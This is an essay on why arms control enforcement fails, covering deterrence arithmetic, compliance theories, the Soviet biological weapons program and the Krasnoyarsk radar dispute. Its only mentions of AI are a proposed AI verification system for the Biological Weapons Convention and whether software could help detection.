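# Enforcement failures in arms control and their lessons for AI

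## What enforcing an arms control agreement involves

In an arms control agreement, states agree to limit or give up certain weapons, or activities such as nuclear testing. No world government enforces these agreements, so when a state breaks its promise, the other parties have to find out, choose a response and bear the burden of carrying it out. A violation is conduct that an agreement forbids, whether or not anyone has detected or proved it. The violator is the state responsible, and an enforcer is a state or group of states that tries to make it comply. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties comply. Enforcement means acting to deter a violation, reverse it or deny the violator its gain.

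Around 1960 the debate over arms control was mostly about detection, especially whether instruments could pick up a secret nuclear test. Fred Iklé, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate neglected what would happen after a violation was detected. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, he wrote that a government planning a violation will go ahead if it thinks it can discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

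*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé found most of the possible reactions to a detected violation weak. He thought world opinion counted for little because "memory is so short". Economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and the injured state might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. He also doubted that sanctions would hold up without military measures to support them.

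Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been with no agreement, for instance by resuming the tests it had given up. A violator that expects only this has little to fear, since it gains if it isn't caught and breaks even if it is ("heads you lose, tails we're even"). Punitive measures, such as a larger arms build-up, aim to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. They also require more of the enforcer, which must accept what he called a "double sacrifice" of heavier defence spending and the risk of a sharper arms race.

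### The enforcer's tasks

An enforcer has to detect the violation, make a finding (a formal judgment, by a state or an international body, that a violation has occurred), decide to respond, impose a penalty, keep the penalty in place and restore compliance. Failure at any step can undo the rest. For example, clear satellite photographs achieve nothing if no government will act on them, and severe sanctions achieve little if the enforcer lifts them before the violator complies.

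To detect violations, states rely on inspectors where a treaty admits them, and on "national technical means", which are their own satellites and other sensors. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that remote sensing works less well for chemical and biological weapons. Much of the equipment is dual use, meaning it has both permitted and forbidden uses.

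Finding that a state has violated a treaty takes judgment as well as measurement. According to Revill and colleagues, the finding depends on how grave the alleged violation is, who alleges it and on what evidence, what means of investigation the treaty provides, and the politics of the time. Governments that keep their evidence secret make it easier for others to call their accusations political. In the "yellow rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Academic critics argued that the yellow substance was the faeces of Asian honey-bees. Roberts writes that many US allies concluded they could not trust the United States to get the evidence right. He adds that other governments must sometimes find it easier to argue about the evidence than to commit to punishing the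 violator.

Enforcement also requires someone who wants to act. During the Cold War, a Soviet violation of a nuclear treaty threatened the United States directly, but in a treaty with a hundred or more members, most may be in no danger from a given violator. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. The stakes may also be unequal, with the violator gaining much more from the violation than the enforcer would gain from stopping it.

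Penalties for violating an arms control agreement range from public criticism and the loss of technical aid, through trade and arms embargoes, to military strikes. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, describes treaty procedures as a "ladder" that starts with consultation and fact-finding and grows more severe if those fail. Outside the treaty's own procedures, general international law lets an injured state withdraw from the treaty or take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach. Dunworth thinks it is not entirely clear whether countermeasures are lawful against a breach of an arms control treaty. All of these steps take time, and the enforcement lag is the time from the start of a violation to a response that hurts the violator.

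Once a penalty is in place, every enforcing state has to maintain it through elections and competing crises. Even then, the penalty may not bring the violator back into compliance. Roberts reviewed four decades of treaties and found few cases where compliance was restored without a change of regime in the violating state.

### Three standards of success

An enforcer can deter a violation, or reverse one by getting the violator to destroy the weapon or close the plant. It can also leave the violation in place but deny the violator most of the benefit.

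Enforcement can reverse a violation, deny the violator its benefits or deter violations in the first place, and it can succeed at one of these without the others. A state that dismantles a weapon after ten years has reversed its violation, but it has had ten years' use of the weapon and its engineers still know how to build another. Denial is sometimes possible even when reversal isn't. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and, as Roberts points out, was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian violations, but defences against such weapons could still reduce what a violator gained from having them. Deterrence is the hardest success to observe, because a violation that did not happen leaves no record. Any study of known violations, such as the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, covers only cases where deterrence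 had already failed.

### The deterrence condition

Iklé's argument can be put as simple arithmetic. Let *G* be what a state gains from a violation, *p* the chance that others detect it, *q* the chance that detection brings a penalty, and *L* the loss that the penalty inflicts. The expected loss is *p* times *q* times *L*, and it deters the state when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a violator would gain 10 from cheating and lose 50 if penalized. Detection is likely (*p* = 0.9), but only one detected violation in ten brings a penalty (*q* = 0.1). The expected loss is then 4.5, less than half the gain, so the violator comes out ahead. Better satellites would hardly change this, since even perfect detection raises the expected loss only to 5. If *q* rises to 0.3 while *p* stays at 0.9, the expected loss is 13.5, which exceeds the gain. At that value of *q*, the expected loss would still exceed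 the gain if *p* fell to just above two-thirds.

*q* can be low even when no single task is hopeless. If a detected violation leads to a finding half the time, a finding leads to a decision to act half the time, and a decision leads to a real penalty half the time, *q* is only 0.125. The size of *L* depends on how long the enforcer keeps the penalty in force. The violator acts on its own estimates of these numbers, which the enforcer can only guess at.

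The formula leaves out timing. A government that expects its gain this year and the penalty in five years may discount the penalty heavily, or expect to be out of office by then. The formula also leaves out whether the violator keeps its gain after detection. A trade embargo and the forced destruction of a weapon might be equally painful, and so deter equally well, but a state under embargo still has the weapon.

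It also ignores mistaken accusations. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, included these in a fuller model. A state in the model faces four possible outcomes. The best for it is a violation that meets no response, with a value of 1, and the worst is an accusation when it has in fact complied, with a value of 0. In between lie accepted compliance, with value *V3*, and a violation that meets a response, with value *V2*. If *x* is the chance that a violation draws a response, and *y* the chance that a complying state escapes accusation, the state does better to comply when

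*x*(1 − *V2*) + *yV3* > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that *V3* is 0.6 and *V2* is 0.2. If the enforcer never accuses an innocent state, responding to slightly more than half of all violations is enough to deter them. If a complying state has only an even chance of escaping accusation, the enforcer must respond to almost nine violations in ten. Once that chance drops to a third, no rate of response is enough, because compliance gives too little protection. With any given set of instruments, an enforcer that acts on thinner evidence catches more violators but also accuses more innocent states.

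### The treaties and the bodies behind them

Five treaties recur in the history of arms control enforcement. Two were between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), and three are open to all states.

| Treaty | Main obligation | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force 1970 | States without nuclear weapons undertake not to make or acquire them | Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who report to its Board of Governors |
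| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force 1975 | Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons | No inspectorate; members consult one another or complain to the Security Council |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed 1972 | The two sides limited their defences against long-range missiles | Each side's own satellites, with a joint commission for disputes |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed 1987 | The two sides gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Satellites and, at first, on-site inspections, with a joint commission for disputes |
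| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force 1997 | Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they hold | Inspectors of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The IAEA and the OPCW can investigate, report and withdraw some privileges of membership. For anything stronger, the three open treaties depend on the United Nations Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member and can authorise force. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto such decisions. A permanent member can therefore block action against itself or a state it protects. The ABM and INF treaties had no body above their joint commissions. If talks there failed, the injured side could tolerate the violation, respond with measures of its own or leave the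 treaty.

### Does compliance depend on punishment?

The deterrence condition assumes that states break agreements on purpose, after weighing gain against loss. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) doubt that this is usual. They argue that states negotiate treaties at length and so mostly sign ones that suit their interests. Officials then follow the rules routinely, because reassessing every obligation takes effort and because they accept that treaties bind them. When a state does fall short, the likelier causes are unclear treaty language, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour technical aid, more openness and better procedures for settling disputes over sanctions, which they consider costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. This became known as the managerial view. They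 grant that deliberate violations occur, and they treat the general tendency to comply as a useful working assumption that no statistics could prove.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with their agreements but reject the conclusion that punishment matters little. They compare treaties to school orchestra programmes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before, but only because it has switched to easier music. States may likewise keep their agreements because they sign undemanding ones. Agreements therefore need to be compared by their "depth", meaning how far each requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

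In their model of a tariff treaty, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating as the agreed cuts grow deeper. Each side can sustain a 5 percent cut by threatening two periods of retaliation, but even a threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, though the punishment need not match the harm done to the other side.

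The record of arms control partly fits this argument. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing numbers, which required little of either side. The 1922 Washington naval treaty required much more of its five signatories, and several of them broke it. Some of its terms, such as "naval base", were unclear, but vague wording cannot explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. The INF Treaty is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, since it abolished a whole class of missiles without formal penalties. They answer that the Soviet political system was changing, so the treaty may have been less deep than it looks. That answer is more persuasive for the agreements of the early 1990s than for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed in 1987.

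The two views are closer than they appear. Chayes and Chayes cite the ABM Treaty as evidence that states feel bound by their commitments. Had the Soviet Union built a forbidden missile defence, they write, the United States would have reacted with hostility across the board, and cooperation would have suffered for a long time. In the deterrence condition, this reaction is a large *L* with a high *q*, even though no clause of the treaty provided for it. They also hold that a high chance of discovery deters by itself, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. This is true when the benefit depends on secrecy, but not when the violator can keep and use its weapon after it is discovered.

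The managerial view describes most noncompliance well. Revill and colleagues report that early problems under the CWC were largely technical, and that outright violations of weapons treaties are rare. Punishment matters for those rare violations, but an enforcer seldom knows at the outset whether it is dealing with one or with a technical problem, and a government that is cheating on purpose has good reason to blame an unclear rule or a shortage of funds.

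## Detecting a violation hidden in permitted work: the Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union violated the BWC from the day it took effect in 1975. Western governments suspected this for fourteen years but had little proof. A senior Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 gave them the proof, but they still could not get the whole program closed.

### What the treaty banned

The BWC bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, along with weapons for delivering them. Members must destroy any such items they already hold or divert them to peaceful use. Whether work is banned therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a fermenter used to make animal vaccine can later be used to make a weapon.

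Britain's draft of the treaty had also banned research and provided for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg's 2014 statement to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Many governments doubted that inspectors could police biology, since so much of the equipment has both civilian and military uses. Member states tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

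Members must cooperate with any investigation the Security Council starts in response to a complaint, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. A complaint against Moscow could publicize the evidence, but it could not force an inspection or a penalty. No state used this complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine over laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry.

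Without inspections, a member that complied with the treaty also could not prove it. The United States destroyed its biological weapons in the early 1970s, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were being converted to cancer research. He complained of the visit's "superficiality", according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that the KGB had briefed them on a secret American program, which did not exist. US agencies had fed Soviet intelligence this falsehood through a double agent until 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the false information did not influence the decision to cheat.

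### Biopreparat

In 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a new program that would use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. Its largest component was Biopreparat, an organization that appeared to be a civilian drug and biotechnology business but answered to a directorate of the Ministry of Defense. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) dates Biopreparat's founding decree to 1973, though many accounts say it was created in 1974.

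The Soviet Union already had a large industry making pharmaceuticals, dietary supplements and protein for animal feed, so new fermenters and microbiologists needed little explanation. A 1974 decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry provided a public reason for the spending. Many Biopreparat plants did make veterinary and medical products, some for export.

Biopreparat also hid the purpose of the work from most of its own staff. New recruits studied how particular microbes cause disease, under orders not to discuss it with the laboratory next door. Those with second-level clearance learned that the work had a military use, but their superiors described it as defence against an American program. Only scientists with third-level clearance learned that they were making weapons. Few of them knew everything that went on in their own institute, so most potential defectors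 could have revealed only a fragment.

Published figures for the program's size differ, partly because some count only Biopreparat and others count the whole program. Smithson puts the whole program at about 65,000 people, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) gives about 70,000 for the whole program and 40,000 for Biopreparat, including 9,000 scientists and engineers. Both sources put the Ministry of Defense's share at about 15,000 and the Ministry of Agriculture's at about 10,000. Both rely heavily on one defector, Ken Alibek, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

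The program kept plants on standby, so it did not have to store all its weapons. Leitenberg counts seven or eight plants ready to produce thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. One of them, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters and could have made 300 tons of anthrax in ten months. A peacetime inspector might have found a plant much too large for its stated business but no anthrax.

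### Sverdlovsk and yellow rain

In April 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, who had been downwind of Compound 19, a military biological institute. By Smithson's account, workers there had failed to replace a ventilation filter, and about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped. Within a year the US Defense Intelligence Agency had reports from four Soviet informants. One was a physician who had spoken to doctors treating the victims, whose symptoms did not fit anthrax caught from food or through a cut in the skin. But a local epidemiologist had told the hospitals that people had eaten contaminated meat, and Soviet officials kept to this story throughout the 1980s.

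The meat story was hard to refute from abroad because anthrax occurs in livestock and can infect people who eat infected meat. American analysts also got details wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a public 1986 booklet, blamed the outbreak on an explosion that released 10 kilograms of anthrax, a hundred times Smithson's figure. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, later said estimates of the Soviet program in those years "went beyond the evidence too many times".

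Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had found the meat story plausible in the 1980s, could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in *Science* in 1994, he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow band running south from Compound 19, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. The band matched the wind direction on April 2, 1979. Bad meat was unlikely to produce this pattern, so the study settled where the anthrax came from, fifteen years after the deaths. It did not by itself prove a violation, since the BWC lets a military laboratory keep some anthrax for defensive work.

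The "yellow rain" charges rested on much weaker evidence. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced that the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia had used mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. He relied on refugees' accounts of a yellow substance falling from aircraft and on traces of toxin in a few samples. Critics including Meselson blamed honey-bees because they had found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen grains with their contents digested. British government chemists tested their own samples and found no mycotoxins, but the US government never withdrew the charge. Allies who lost trust in it over yellow rain had less reason to believe its correct accusation about Sverdlovsk.

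### The defection and the private protest

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the program. His account overturned British and American analysts' assumption that a state with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta five weeks later and did not mention the program.

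Soviet officials guessed what Pasechnik would reveal. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers from those months. On January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet position of never having had biological weapons. Within a week the Foreign Ministry had dropped the idea, calling its draft "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

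The American and British ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint private protest on May 14, 1990. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but the Soviet records point to May. They include a deputy foreign minister's notes of the meeting and a letter about biological weapons that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent to Gorbachev on May 15. Leitenberg's own count of Western appeals to Moscow also begins in May.

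Two days after Zaikov's letter, US Secretary of State James Baker handed Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze a paper on the program during a drive to Zagorsk. Shevardnadze replied that "he didn't think it could be so" but would check. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev at Camp David in June. In August Shevardnadze met Baker with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen appeals by senior American and British figures between May 1990 and July 1991, none of which ended the program.

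### Private pressure or public accusation

The two governments could have published what they knew, but they had several reasons not to. Gorbachev was negotiating over German reunification and large cuts in nuclear and conventional arms, which seemed to matter more to Western security than the biological program. A public scandal might have wrecked those talks and strengthened the Soviet hard-liners, who attempted a coup in August 1991. A quiet approach gave Gorbachev a chance to close the program without humiliation. It also spared Washington another public argument over evidence so soon after the one over yellow rain.

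The argument for going public was that Moscow could issue denials without consequence as long as the dispute stayed secret. Soviet officials clearly feared exposure, and some of the pressure for the truth came from inside the country. In August 1990, Natalya Zenova demanded an investigation of Sverdlovsk in *Military Secret* (1990), an article in the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta*. Publicity would also have brought in other BWC members, who had a stake in the treaty but did not know about the protest.

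It matters whether Gorbachev was willing to stop the program once he knew of it, and accounts differ. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before May 1990 is unclear and notes that Zaikov's letter misled even him. Smithson, drawing on Alibek's memoir, writes that Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar plan for new biological weapons in 1987 and later ordered that work resume once Western visitors had left. Leitenberg considers Politburo documents certain proof that Gorbachev knew of the program while denying it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Leitenberg also stresses that Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev, whose hold on power was then at its weakest.

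The private approach made sense in May 1990, but less so after Shevardnadze's denial in August, when further appeals carried no deadline or threat. Bush and Thatcher could have set a date after which they would publish the evidence, keeping the early advantages of discretion while giving Moscow a reason to act. Nobody can know whether this would have worked or would have helped bring Gorbachev down sooner. In terms of the deterrence condition, Pasechnik had made detection nearly certain, but the chance of a penalty stayed close to zero.

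### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Agreement

The appeals won access to some sites, and American and British experts first visited Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The Soviet side had chosen which sites to show, hidden whatever it could move and made the staff memorize cover stories. The visitors still saw chambers for testing explosive and airborne dispersal, and safety equipment far beyond what the declared work required. They left more suspicious than when they arrived. Inspectors who knew the science could therefore recognize a weapons plant even after its owners had cleaned it, but their governments did not apply enough pressure to close it.

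Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik had. American officials were slow to absorb it. One scientist dismissed Alibek's description of engineered germs as "sheer fantasy", until a veteran of the old US weapons program joined the interviews. Some of the doubts were reasonable. The CIA and the Pentagon thought Alibek exaggerated how much agent the plants could make, although visits to Stepnogorsk later revealed enormous capacity. Alibek also described intercontinental missiles armed with smallpox and plague, but Leitenberg found no evidence that such warheads existed.

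Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, officially acknowledged the violation in 1992, only after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and ordered the program closed. But the officers who had run it kept their posts. In its declaration to other BWC members that year, Russia played down what the program had achieved, and its diplomats went back to blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

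After more defectors reported that work was continuing, Washington and London pressed Russia into the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992. Russia promised to open its biological facilities, including the military ones, to American and British visitors, but the agreement set no penalty for refusing a visit. Experts visited more civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russian negotiators dragged out the talks on the military laboratories until the three governments gave up in 1996. By then, Leitenberg writes, Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Bill Clinton.

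Grants achieved more than protests at the civilian institutes. Russia's economic collapse had left many of their scientists unpaid, and American and European programs offered them money for peaceful research. The grants also brought Western partners into the institutes, and Leitenberg credits the aid with establishing that the Biopreparat and agricultural sites had moved to legitimate work. Chayes and Chayes recommend this kind of remedy. The aid did not reach the Ministry of Defense's three main laboratories, which remained closed to outsiders.

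### Which signs were visible

Smithson studied what outsiders could have noticed about the Soviet program and Iraq's smaller one. She visited 16 Soviet facilities, interviewed more than a hundred of their scientists, and compared their accounts with declassified intelligence.

Satellite and aerial photographs were of limited use. American analysts had pictures of Vozrozhdeniye Island, the open-air test site in the Aral Sea, by 1957. A 1965 report still did not label it a biological test site, because the test grids looked too small, the island had no sophisticated airstrip and people lived on another island three miles away. At Stepnogorsk, the storage bunkers were visible from above, but the production buildings looked like any other factory. In Iraq, analysts searching for fences, guard towers and heavy air-handling equipment missed the main production plant.

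Other signs were clearer in retrospect. Reviews of Soviet scientific journals had pointed to genetic engineering of dangerous germs, and several ministries appeared to be involved. After the Sverdlovsk deaths, soldiers decontaminated the area and officials forbade cremations, which made little sense if bad meat was the cause. Smithson concludes that Western agencies missed some valid signs and discounted others they had noticed. Defectors, site visits and the later work to dismantle plants finally confirmed the Soviet program.

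She recommends that intelligence agencies regularly question former weapons scientists, inspectors and even the technicians who install laboratory equipment. That is sensible, but analysts cannot learn from two programs that turned out to be real how often the same signs appear in innocent countries. A vaccine laboratory might also have high fences and unusually strict safety measures.

### The dispute since 2025

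In its April 2025 compliance report, the State Department (2025) accused Russia of maintaining an offensive biological weapons program. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological agents. The public evidence does not prove this. The report cites Russia's secrecy about the past, its annual declarations of "nothing new to declare" and the costly renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, the town Baker and Shevardnadze visited when it was called Zagorsk. A renovated virus laboratory could be used for either defence or attack. In May 2024, almost half a century after the original violation began, the United States imposed sanctions on several Russian institutes and companies for work connected with chemical or biological weapons. The two governments held no talks on the matter that year.

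Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Zilinskas writes, Russian officials have retracted Yeltsin's admission and maintained that even the Soviet program was purely defensive. Russia has also made accusations against Ukraine. In June 2026 its Defense Ministry said that newly declassified American documents supported these claims, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study these diseases too, so neither the map nor the renovation of a Russian institute proves that there is a weapons program.

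A death at a Siberian plague research centre caused a further dispute in October 2026. Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of it (Atlantic Council, *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory*, 2026), and the State Department formally asked Moscow for more information (Knox, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague*, 2026). The United States also warned that Russia's silence went against its international health obligations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). This complaint is narrower than a charge under the BWC. A plague institute has lawful reasons to handle plague, so a worker's death there does not show what the work was for.

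Meanwhile, on September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NTI, a Washington group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the idea. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, found little substance in it. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged BWC members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. When members met in Geneva that December (BWC Meeting of States Parties, *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties*, 2025), the treaty still had no verification system.

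Software could plausibly help search journals, equipment sales and satellite images for signs like those analysts overlooked in the 1980s. It would have been less useful at Stepnogorsk, where the evidence was inside the buildings. Smithson expects that the BWC would still need inspectors even with a useful AI system.

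## Holding out for full correction: the Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983 American intelligence analysts found a huge radar under construction in central Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow it. Six years later the Soviet government promised unconditionally to tear it down and admitted that it had broken the treaty. Of the four cases the National Institute for Public Policy compared, this is the only one in which the violation was reversed peacefully.

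### Why a radar's location mattered

The ABM Treaty limited each side to a few interceptor missiles (after 1974, 100 launchers at a single site) so that neither could defend its whole territory. If both countries remained open to retaliation, neither would gain by striking first. The danger was "breakout", in which one side secretly prepared a nationwide defence and then deployed it quickly. A country could stockpile interceptors and launchers secretly, but it also needed large radars to track incoming warheads. Soviet radars of this kind took five to seven years to build and were too big to hide, so limiting radars gave each side years of warning.

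Both governments also wanted early warning of a missile attack, which takes the same kind of radar. Article VI(b) of the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the border facing outward can detect incoming missiles, but it cannot track them over the interior, where interceptors would need its guidance. Each side could check a radar's position and direction by satellite, without having to prove what it was for. The one loophole was that a large radar for tracking objects in space could be built anywhere. American negotiators had asked for the right to approve such radars, and then for advance notice of them, but the Soviet side refused both.

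The new radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced northeast across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Ronald Reagan's 1988 instructions to his negotiators. American officials named it after Krasnoyarsk, the nearest large city. Its receiver building was about 80 metres tall and 150 metres long. Construction probably began in 1981 or 1982, so American analysts took a year or more to notice it, perhaps because they had little reason to search that region.

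### Why the Soviet Union built it there

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the radar to a plan that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. The radar would close a gap in early-warning coverage to the northeast. A legal site was available near Norilsk, in the Arctic, but builders would have had to work on permafrost without adequate roads or railways. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon quotes two former Soviet arms control officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov, who wrote that the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff tipped the decision toward the cheaper inland site.

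According to these former officials, Moscow knew that the site broke the treaty and expected the United States to find it, but thought Washington would treat it as a technicality. In the deterrence condition, *p* was close to 1 and *q* seemed close to 0, so saving on construction costs was enough to make the violation worthwhile. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that the Soviet Union should have negotiated an exception instead.

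Officials in the US Defense Department suspected that the site was chosen to guide interceptors in a nationwide defence. Former Soviet officials had an obvious motive to give a more innocent explanation, but the CIA did not. According to *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), the CIA also concluded in a secret 1986 report that the radar was meant to fill the early-warning gap and that its builders had wanted to save money and be near transport. The government declassified the report only in 2000. The cost explanation is more likely, though a radar built for early warning could still have helped a missile defence later.

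### Soviet explanations and offers

A few months after the discovery, the United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's joint body for disputes. Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge its compliance before it began operating. The first claim did not fit the design, because the antenna was angled toward the horizon, where missiles would appear, and could not cover the sky directly overhead. It would rarely have had useful satellites in view, and the Soviet Union had other radars better suited to tracking them.

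The commission had handled earlier disputes well. Matthew Bunn's 1990 book *The ABM Treaty and National Security* quotes a 1982 US government statement that every Soviet activity questioned there had either stopped or been satisfactorily explained. But the delegates had no authority to depart from their governments' positions, so they could clear up a misunderstanding but not reverse a decision the Politburo had approved.

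Some Soviet officials had stopped believing the space-tracking story. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms control specialist, wrote in a note later released by the National Security Archive that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b). From 1985 Gorbachev and Shevardnadze, his foreign minister, mostly avoided the story in private talks and proposed trades instead. They first offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain.

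In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist close to Gorbachev, brought members of the US Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The members of Congress concluded that it was an early-warning radar, poorly suited to tracking satellites or guiding interceptors, but argued that it was not yet a violation because it was unfinished. Accepting that argument would have defeated the purpose of the rule, which was to give warning while a radar was still being built. But the visit made the Soviet cover story harder to maintain. In October Gorbachev told George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that construction would stop for a year. Shultz answered that the radar had to be dismantled.

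A month later, six senior Soviet officials, including Shevardnadze, signed a memo that the National Security Archive has published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They recommended pressing for a trade over the American radars. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would remove the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if both sides agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. A Soviet official publicly made a version of this offer in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, while still insisting that the radar was for tracking space objects.

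In September 1988 Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space research centre. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz that month and warned that the public would not understand an American refusal. Shultz was willing to consider a centre there, but only if the radar was gone.

### Why the United States wanted the buildings destroyed

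Removing the electronics would have disabled the radar temporarily, but the Soviet Union could have put them back much faster than it could build a new station. As Nitze and Timbie explained in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Shultz that September, a solution had to eliminate the early-warning capability and restore the long construction time the negotiators of 1972 had counted on. That meant removing the two antennas and the buildings that held them, though the power supply and some support structures might stay.

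American officials were less firm about penalties. In May 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States had never ratified. He cited Soviet violations in general, and no American response was aimed specifically at Krasnoyarsk. There is also no evidence that senior officials considered economic sanctions.

Reagan's main threat was to refuse new agreements. In March 1987 he called compliance with existing commitments "an essential prerequisite" for future treaties, but he signed the INF Treaty that December with the radar still standing. The following year, a senator tried to delay the treaty until Reagan certified full Soviet compliance with earlier agreements, as Thomas Moore recalls in *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (War on the Rocks). The administration opposed the proposal, and the Senate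 rejected it.

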